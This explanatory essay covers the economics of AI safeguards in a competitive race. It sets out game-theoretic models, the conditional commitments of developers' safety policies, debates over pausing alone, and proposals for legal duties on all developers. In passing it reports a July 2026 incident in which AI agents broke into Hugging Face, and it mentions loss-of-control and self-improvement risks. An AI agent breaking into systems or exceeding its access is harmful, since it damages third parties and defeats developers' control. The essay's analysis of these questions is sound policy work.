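# When costly AI safeguards favour less careful developers: racing, regulation and coordination

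## How a costly safeguard can put a careful developer behind

A safeguard is any measure an artificial intelligence (AI) developer takes to reduce the harm its AI may do. Examples include testing a model before release, blocking dangerous requests, checking who the users are, and delaying a release for some months. All of these cost the developer something. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. A careful developer, meaning one that bears more of these costs than its rivals, may therefore lose ground to a less careful one, and the world may end up no safer.

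A costly safeguard can put a careful developer behind in two ways. A rival can skip the safeguard and spend the time and money on moving faster. The people the safeguard is meant to stop can also find a way round it, sometimes by using the rival's product. If getting round it costs them less than the safeguard costs the developer, the developer is paying for protection it does not get.

### What safeguards cost, and who bears the harm

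Safety cost, also called the safety tax or the alignment tax, is everything a developer gives up to use a safeguard, whether money, computing power, time, revenue or capability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists its components. Besides losing time, a developer spends on curating data, testing, research into a system's social effects and sometimes technical work to make the system reliable. It may accept a weaker product, as a maker of self-driving cars does when it caps their speed. It may also give up revenue by declining to build a lucrative system, such as face recognition that threatens civil liberties.

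Competition makes delay more harmful. A monopolist that delays loses some months of sales, but a developer in a race may lose the lead to a rival, which can then lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and talent first. The value of coming first is uncertain, however. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and see what sells and what regulators allow, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. They present their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

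A developer may recover some of what it spends on safety. Customers may pay more for a product they believe to be safe, and fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits and less damage to the developer's reputation. These incentives are much weaker when the harm is what economists call an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who chose the action. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give an example in the second *International AI Safety Report*. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it is unclear how well existing liability law can cope. Askell and colleagues also mention in passing that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight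 to disasters that would cause losses larger than it could cover.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or careless. (In reality care is a matter of degree.) The risk of a disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one is careless and 25% if both are. If only one is careless, it moves faster and wins 80% of the time; otherwise each is equally likely to win. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer suffers a further loss, L. This can include both money and how much the developer's leaders mind the harm to other people.

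The payoffs are expected values. If both developers are careful, they avoid disaster with probability 0.95 and each wins the prize half the time, so each expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5, less 0.05L for the chance of disaster. A careless developer with a careful rival has a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster and a 0.8 chance of winning, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, less 0.2L. The same calculation gives the other cells.

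| A developer's expected payoff if | Formula | L = 0 | L = 200 | L = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both are careful | 47.5 − 0.05L | 47.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| it alone is careless | 64 − 0.2L | 64 | 24 | −36 |
| it alone is careful | 16 − 0.2L | 16 | −24 | −84 |
| both are careless | 37.5 − 0.25L | 37.5 | −12.5 | −87.5 |

When L = 0, a developer that expects a careful rival can get 47.5 by being careful or 64 by being careless. If it expects a careless rival, it can get 16 by being careful or 37.5 by being careless. Carelessness pays more in both cases, so both developers are careless and get 37.5 each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful.

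This is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the name to a 1950s RAND thought experiment in which two captured partners in crime each choose whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each over a race, while two who always play safe earn 59 each. The game is a dilemma only because unsafe players also risk losing everything. Without that risk, both players would simply prefer that both be unsafe. On these figures, the safe pair does better on average once the risk passes about 13%.

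Over time, a prisoner's dilemma between developers can turn into a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety level because the others do, until all are less safe than each would prefer. In the example, one developer cuts its safety work and pulls ahead. The other's expected payoff is now only 16, so it cuts its own safety work too, which raises the payoff to 37.5. The two are level again, but the risk of disaster is five times what it was at the start. Askell and colleagues ask why the same thing does not happen everywhere, for instance among drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

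Even a developer that cares about avoiding disaster can do better by being careless. If L is 100, a disaster does each developer further harm equal to losing the whole prize. Carelessness still has a higher payoff against a careful rival (44 against 42.5) and a much higher one against a careless rival (12.5 against −4). When the rival is careless, the developer's own care would lower the risk of disaster only from 25% to 20%, while reducing its chance of winning from 50% to 20%. This reasoning underlies the argument "if we don't build it, then they will", which the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* states and then disputes.

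*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, includes a prediction that competition will push firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harm is probable. This is an opinion rather than a record of how firms have behaved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all push firms to be more careful.

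The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose a disaster also does 1,000 of harm to outsiders. At L = 0, a developer that turns careless against a careful rival gains 16.5 and its rival loses 31.5. The expected harm to outsiders rises by 150, and neither developer pays any of it. If a court could make the two developers split the 1,000 equally, L would be 500 and their incentives would be quite different. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also assume that firms count only their own losses, and note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they counted social losses too.

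### How a larger loss changes the game

At L = 200, a developer with a careful rival gets 37.5 from being careful and 24 from being careless, so it now prefers to be careful. If its rival is careless, it gets −24 from being careful and −12.5 from being careless, so it prefers to be careless. Each developer therefore wants to match the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter will go for the stag if confident that the other will too, and will otherwise settle for a hare.

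Being careful is the better bet only if a developer is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. At L = 200, being careful gains the developer 13.5 if the rival is careful and loses it 11.5 if the rival is not, so the chance of a careful rival must exceed 46%. This threshold rises to 91% at L = 120 and falls to about 3% at L = 400.

At L = 500, care is best whatever the rival does (22.5 against −36 if the rival is careful, and −84 against −87.5 if it is careless). The boundaries between the three games are the values of L at which care and carelessness have equal payoffs. Against a careful rival, 47.5 − 0.05L = 64 − 0.2L, which gives L = 110. Against a careless rival, 16 − 0.2L = 37.5 − 0.25L, which gives L = 430. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive similar thresholds from a formal model, with one level of loss from a catastrophe at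 which a state pauses if its rival pauses, and another at which it pauses even if its rival races.

The probability of disaster can also change the game, and Grace (2022) varies it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In her version, building AI costs 1, a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, and a disaster costs each side 10. With a 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds, building alone is worth −1 on average, against 0 if nobody builds, so a side should hold back if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to build, it should build too. When disaster is very unlikely, the game is an ordinary arms race, and when it is very likely, nobody wants to build. Grace says that her numbers are made up. The numbers in the two-developer example are also made up, so we can't tell from either set which game real developers are in.

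The value of winning also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma between states that could race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They also think a mutual race is more dangerous than its advocates believe, so they lower its payoff from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because on their figures racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one (1 rather than 0). If the payoff for racing alone were somewhat lower still, the game would become a stag hunt.

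In the two-developer example, the corresponding number is the careless developer's 80% chance of winning. With L = 0, lowering that chance below about 59% would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and lowering it below about 53% would make being careful the best choice whatever the other developer did. The dispute over first-mover advantage is therefore partly about which game developers are playing.

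### Enforcement or assurance

Promises do not help in a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 0, a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to be careful still gains 16.5 by breaking its own. The payoffs have to change, and the obvious way to change them is to penalise carelessness. A penalty above 21.5 that is certain to be imposed makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the penalty must be above 43.

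In a stag hunt, such as the game at L = 200, a developer has no wish to cheat if it trusts its rival, but it needs assurance that the rival will be careful. Inspection is still useful, mainly because it lets each side see that the other is being careful. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is strategically sound, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Every change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, and some changes work only in the stag hunt.

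Assurance fails if the developers disagree enough about the danger. Suppose one estimates L at 50 and the other at 200. The first will be careless whatever the other does. The second can predict this, and its best response is to be careless too, so the less worried developer sets the level of safety for both. If the second had estimated L at 500, it would have stayed careful and had a one-in-five chance of winning.

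Both remedies also fail if care does not reduce the risk. Suppose that misusers can defeat the safeguards so easily that the risk of disaster stays at 25% however careful the developers are. Two careful developers then expect 37.5 − 0.25L each, the same as two careless ones, and a lone careless developer expects 60 − 0.25L. The expected loss of 0.25L is the same whatever the developers do, so it doesn't affect their choices. However large L is, a developer gains nothing by being careful, and a law or an agreement that forced both to be careful would leave the risk at 25%.

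People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about what a careful developer, or a government, should do. Some hold that a careful developer should adopt costly safeguards even if nobody follows. Others reply that a developer should not hold back without assurance that rivals will too, because doing so mostly hands the lead to less careful developers. Supporters of regulation want the law to require the safeguards of every developer, so that none gains by skipping them. Supporters of pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, want rivals to agree to slow down together and to let each other check that they have.

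## Should a careful developer bear the cost alone?

Unilateral restraint means slowing down or adding safeguards without assurance that rivals will do the same. The dispute is mainly about expensive forms of restraint, such as delaying a model by months or giving up frontier development altogether. Companies, countries and individual employees all face versions of this choice.

### What the careful lose by stopping

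Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, briefly argues against a careful developer bearing the cost alone in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It reasons that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, so the pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

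Much safety research needs the newest models, so a company that no longer builds them can study only its own older models or whatever its rivals let it see. It also risks losing customers, investors and researchers to those rivals every week it holds back, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. A comment under the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that halting alone is not credible without assurances and "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

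The argument from influence is less obvious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces then spread them through the industry. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his main example. Amodei says many recruits have told him that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Amodei is relying on memory and has a stake in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. Mowshowitz likes it too, but replies that a company can set an example from second place. He also thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence, meaning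 AI far more capable than any person. The argument from influence therefore gives a developer a reason to stay close to the frontier, but it can do that while being some months slower than it could be.

The claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe is also incomplete. In the earlier example of two developers, being careful alone still made disaster less likely. For a lone pause to make disaster more likely, the risk must depend on who gets ahead, and having the careful developer ahead instead of a rival must reduce the risk by more than the careful developer adds by racing.

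### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other frontier developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of others from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

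The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that the AI would not make even users backed by the most capable states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its published risk reports. Anthropic does not guarantee that these measures would meet the recommended standard.

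An appendix to the policy contains three conditional commitments, which are promises to bear a safety cost only if, or only while, certain things are true of rivals.

| What Anthropic must believe | What it then promises | Will it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
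| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

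In version 3.0, "highly capable" roughly meant a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. By July 2026, Anthropic had changed the test in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is doing the research. The two promises to delay don't apply to frontier models that aren't highly capable in this sense.

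None of these promises commits Anthropic to wait if a competitor with weak safeguards is about level with it. A player in a stag hunt behaves the same way, taking care if the others do. Because the promise to match depends on all competitors, a single careless one would release Anthropic from it. A single secretive one might too, since Anthropic asks for strong evidence and expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

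In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to improve its models' safety. Anthropic describes the change as mostly a clarification. The change allows the company to pause alone but does not require it to.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, reports a second reason for the new policy, besides competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards, or even pause, once a model reached a higher level of dangerous capability. That gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached that level, and a developer with such a policy may also become slower to find dangerous capabilities in its models.

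People also disagree about how much changed. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the revision points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same person concedes that readers could easily mistake the old policy for a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on another copy of the post calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". I think the commenter is closer to right, because a company's reputation suffers much less when its promise already contains the exception than when it must publicly rewrite the promise to get out of it.

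OpenAI had adopted a competitor clause ten months earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers how it tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on threats from advanced AI.

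OpenAI may lower its requirements when one rival is careless, while Anthropic promises to raise its safeguards when all its rivals are careful. OpenAI's condition about overall risk makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little danger. The condition makes less sense for an AI system that might act against its developer's wishes, because each additional unsafe system is another chance for something to go wrong. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would limit a race to the bottom if OpenAI can see what safeguards the rival actually has.

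The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the April 2025 version as the one applied to its new model, Astra.

### Alexander's argument against "SURA"

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in not stopping alone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he supports a global pause. In "Against SURA", published in autumn 2026, he coined the abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz's reply quotes his definition. Under SURA, companies that take alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously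 should quit, whether they work on capability or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries carry on.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives come through Plan C. In those futures, it matters a great deal whether the people building the most advanced AI care about alignment. If everyone who cares has followed the advice to stop, only people who don't will be left to build it. Alexander would support Plan A while preparing to carry out Plan C as well as possible. He also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely to succeed.

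In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander puts the overall probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. He guesses that a really good version of Plan C would fail a little less than half as often, so he puts its chance of success above 90%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "incredibly wild" to bet on solving alignment alone with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz is much less confident than Alexander. He thinks it is easy to see how the chance of catastrophe could be 90% or more. The alignment plan may not be workable, companies may carry out a workable plan badly, or they may succeed and then use the resulting AI in a way that still ends in disaster. If he is right, keeping careful people in the race preserves only a small chance of success, and Alexander's argument is much weaker.

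### The case for stopping anyway

The moral argument for stopping is that nobody should help to build something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who continues needs "a damn good reason". He calls such work "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule even if it also does some good. He completely rejects the usual excuse that somebody else would build the thing anyway. If several companies can each truthfully say that the others would carry on, that excuse clears all of them, although together they are producing the danger.

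Mowshowitz is not a deontologist and does not treat the rule as absolute. He accepts that weighing costs and benefits may at some point require a person to do something somewhat evil, but he wants that person to admit that it is evil. He also dismisses Alexander's comparison with people who use frontier models. An individual user's effect on the market is tiny, and Mowshowitz is appalled that anyone would equate using a model with working on the dangerous system itself.

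One difficulty with the moral argument is that it mainly restrains developers who believe it. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to stop, so an appeal to conscience leads the worried developers to leave first. Someone who thinks the rule is absolute can accept this, because on that view each person answers for their own acts and the rule is not meant to reduce total risk. Anyone who gives consequences any weight, as Mowshowitz would, also has to ask what stopping achieves.

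His reply on this question is more moderate than his rhetoric. He agrees that it would hurt Plan C if everyone who cares about alignment stopped. But each employee or company decides only for itself, and he thinks it is unclear whether one more resignation or one company's pause would help or hurt. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help Plan A, and on balance Plan C too. He agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for both plans, but does not think it follows that each person or group must work on both.

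Resignations can attract public attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a public warning. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from that month, Jasmine Sun says his post spread far beyond the usual audience, reaching the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers among others. But she also points to a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to existing public anger about data centres. Because all three came in one summer, we can't say how much the resignation contributed to public attention, and that attention falls well short of an agreement to slow down.

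On 3 November 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposed a less drastic way of going first. Under his plan, a developer pauses, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and ends the pause if others do not follow. This answers much of the case against stopping, because product staff can keep earning revenue from existing models and alignment staff still have the company's own models to study. 80,000 Hours also points out that people could keep using today's AI systems if companies stopped building more powerful ones. If no rival follows, the developer returns to the race with its organisation intact, though it has lost some of its lead.

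A temporary pause can still fail. Rivals who know it is temporary may wait for it to end, and a developer that keeps extending the pause ends up in the position Anthropic describes. Some of its researchers may also leave for companies that are still building.

A pause that begins only once rivals have agreed to pause too requires less of a developer, but Irving argues that it is not simply easier to obtain, because the condition depends on ambiguous evidence about rivals. Before Anthropic's promise to match others applies, for example, somebody must decide whether every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that its models are safe. A company that wants to continue can always find some doubt about that. If several companies made the same promise and none had yet shown that it was careful, each could keep its word while all of them raced. A developer can begin Irving's pause without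 judging its rivals, but the ambiguity returns when it has to decide whether enough of them have followed.

### The argument between countries

The US administration argues against restraint at the national level. President Trump has treated AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. On this view, a country that holds back would lose sales and also hand military and political power to a government that threatens its own people and others. Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress did not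 enact, argued that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

The administration's attitude had not softened by September 2026. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump called it a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. The participants in the ChinaTalk discussion also talked about a response from David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, whether product liability could work instead, and what cures for cancer would be lost in an eighteen-month pause.

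The objection about China is strongest against a country that stops alone. In Alexander's March 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America and China both pause the training of new models. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter would rather hear other objections, such as that China might refuse the agreement or secretly break it. These are serious problems for a joint pause, but Vance's warning about regulation at home does not address them.

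In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) takes the danger from authoritarian states seriously but still favours what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He argues that making each new level of AI safe takes time, and that the work fails if the next level arrives too soon, even if AI systems do most of it. Opponents of restraint can deny that this could realistically happen, but Carlsmith thinks those who admit it could are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

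Above all, Carlsmith wants to build "the brakes", so that governments and companies can slow down if the evidence of danger becomes stronger. He lists several ways using them could do harm. A country might unwisely give ground to authoritarian regimes, or a badly judged slowdown might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up during a pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it. International schemes might concentrate power over AI in few hands. Restraint is also hard to enforce for long, because governments can track large collections of chips more easily than improvements in algorithms, and better algorithms let a developer do more with whatever chips escape control. Carlsmith makes a strong case for having the option to slow down, but his argument doesn't settle whether a country should use that option alone.

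Abiri calls the administration's position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if deregulation creates a lasting lead, oversight substantially slows innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country more secure. He rejects all three assumptions.

He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which shows that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Most of the research he draws on about the cost of oversight concerns environmental rules, which on the whole have had small effects on competitiveness. He thinks a country that drops its safeguards may also make itself less secure, because dangerous capabilities spread to its adversaries. He expects this to help information warfare first and bioweapons later, and fears that countries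 will eventually race to deploy systems that none of them can control.

The figures on the gap only partly support him. They measure test scores, and two systems with similar scores may differ a good deal in what they can do. They also predate the models of 2026. If followers do catch up within months, a lead is less valuable, but restraint is also riskier because a country that stops can lose its lead just as quickly. The effect of a pause also depends on why followers are catching up. It will slow those who are copying the leader, but not those who are making their own discoveries.

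Advocates of racing can also reply that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI systems are doing most AI research, since it might then grow quickly. Abiri's evidence comes from before that point and can't rule this out. His argument is stronger against the idea that every safety rule helps China. A rule that slows development only a little can be worth having even if China does not adopt it, and one can reject the Regulation Sacrifice without supporting a unilateral halt.

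### What the answer depends on

A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each have a 50% chance of being first to build very advanced AI. The risk of disaster is 15% if the careful one is first and 30% if the careless one is. While both race, the overall risk is the average, 22.5%.

If the careful developer quits for good and nobody follows, the careless one is certain to be first and the risk rises to 30%. But quitting might persuade the rival to slow down too. Suppose the risk then falls to 5%. If *s* is the chance that the rival follows, quitting leads to a risk of 5*s* + 30(1 − *s*) percent, which is below 22.5% only if *s* is greater than 30%.

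Now suppose the developer tries a pause like Irving's. If the rival does not follow, the developer resumes with a 40% chance of being first, so the risk is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 24%. The pause reduces the expected risk if 5*s* + 24(1 − *s*) is below 22.5, which is true when *s* is above about 8%. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

| What the careful developer does | Threshold if its risk is 15% | Threshold if its risk is 27% |
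| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses, and returns with a 40% chance of being first | 8% | 1% |
| Pauses, and returns with a 20% chance of being first | 20% | 4% |
| Quits for good | 30% | 6% |

These numbers are invented and cover only the risk of disaster, so someone who thinks it wrong to build the system at all will not be persuaded by them. For everyone else, they illustrate how that risk depends on the size of the lead, the chance that rivals reciprocate and the benefit of having a careful leader.

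How far a failed pause sets a developer back depends on the size of its lead. A developer six months ahead can stop for three months and still be in front if its rivals do not speed up, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind at once. This is presumably why Anthropic promises to delay alone only while it has a significant lead. A developer that uses up its lead by pausing over today's models may also have none left when models are more dangerous. Someone who expects the worst danger to come later therefore has a reason to save the lead, though a rival may catch up in the meantime.

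It is harder to judge in advance whether rivals would reciprocate. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They described intense pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow". This level of support suggests that a company that paused would have sympathisers inside its rivals. But the signatories asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and they do not decide what their companies do. An advocate of pausing first needs only a modest chance that rivals will follow, provided that the company can end the pause without being crippled by it.

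The benefit of a careful leader is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody has yet built the systems in question. Alexander thinks a really good effort by careful developers would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half. Mowshowitz considers even the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the careful developer's 15% in the example should be much closer to the careless one's 30%, and even a slight chance that others would follow would justify a pause.

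## The case for legal duties on every developer

A legal duty that binds every developer leaves the cost of safeguards in place but stops it from putting careful developers at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of two developers, if neither loses anything in a disaster except the prize, a law that makes both careful raises each developer's expected payoff from 37.5 to 47.5, and each still wins half the time.

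The law has to cover nearly every developer with a serious chance of winning the race. In the same example, binding only one developer lowers the risk of disaster from 25% to 20% and gives its rival an 80% chance of winning. Binding both lowers the risk to 5%. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever one careless competitor is enough to create most of the danger.

### Medicines and aircraft

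In 1937 more than a hundred Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Since 1962 manufacturers have also had to show that it works. Trials are slow and expensive, but because the law requires them of every company, none can get to market first by skipping them.

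Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. Companies could experiment and invest as fast as they like, but each new model would need a thorough evaluation before general release. This would suit harms that begin when customers use a model. It would do little about a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, just as an unapproved drug can injure trial volunteers. It would also do little about a model that helps to build a more capable successor, which a drug cannot do.

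Aviation combines approval with liability and insurance. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers. The Montreal Convention, an international treaty, requires airlines to compensate injured passengers up to a set sum even if the airline was not at fault. It also requires governments to make airlines carry insurance to cover these claims.

Even so, competition with Airbus helped to produce the Boeing 737 Max. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul jet, and within months American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was ready to buy it. Boeing dropped its plans for a new aircraft and fitted larger engines to the 737. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It left the software out of the pilots' manual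 and worked to avoid compulsory simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee later blamed, among other things, the financial pressure to compete with the A320neo and the regulator's weak oversight.

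Boeing and Airbus had to meet comparable standards, but such rules make competitors equally careful only where a regulator can check. Boeing saved time and money on safety work that the regulator had largely left Boeing to check itself. The prospect of liability did not prevent this, although the crashes cost the company more than $20 billion.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law for frontier AI with five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compliance to be mandatory for frontier companies, as it is in aviation and medicines, because a single company that ignores a voluntary standard could endanger the public.

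| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks, and the government can block training, internal use or release |
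| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | A significantly more capable model may not help to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety and security |

Under testing, the government can block a model only if it finds that the model presents an unacceptable risk. Under pacing, it could also block a model for being too capable for its safeguards, even if nobody had identified an imminent danger. The developer would therefore have to show that its safeguards had kept up. According to Diario TI, Amodei proposes no actual thresholds.

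He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Anthropic's lobbying may have been less demanding. Diario TI, relying on TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that came to light in October would have overridden state laws.

The proposal's force depends on who judges the assessments. Mowshowitz supports requiring them but does not know how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. Some politicians think the proposal is too weak for other reasons. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*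 (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait would do

The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Amodei's target is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involved. Companies have used AI for smaller parts of their research for years, and he wants a principled line somewhere between that and full self-improvement. During the wait, a developer could still use its new model for narrow purposes such as safety and security research, but would have to continue its capability research with older models.

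Suppose that AI does all the research and each new model takes 90 days to build. A 75-day wait lengthens each round to 165 days, so about two rounds fit in a year instead of four. If better AI cuts the building time to 10 days, there would be 36 rounds a year without the wait but only about four with it. The wait does not shrink as AI gets faster, and it slows research little if AI contributes little to it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

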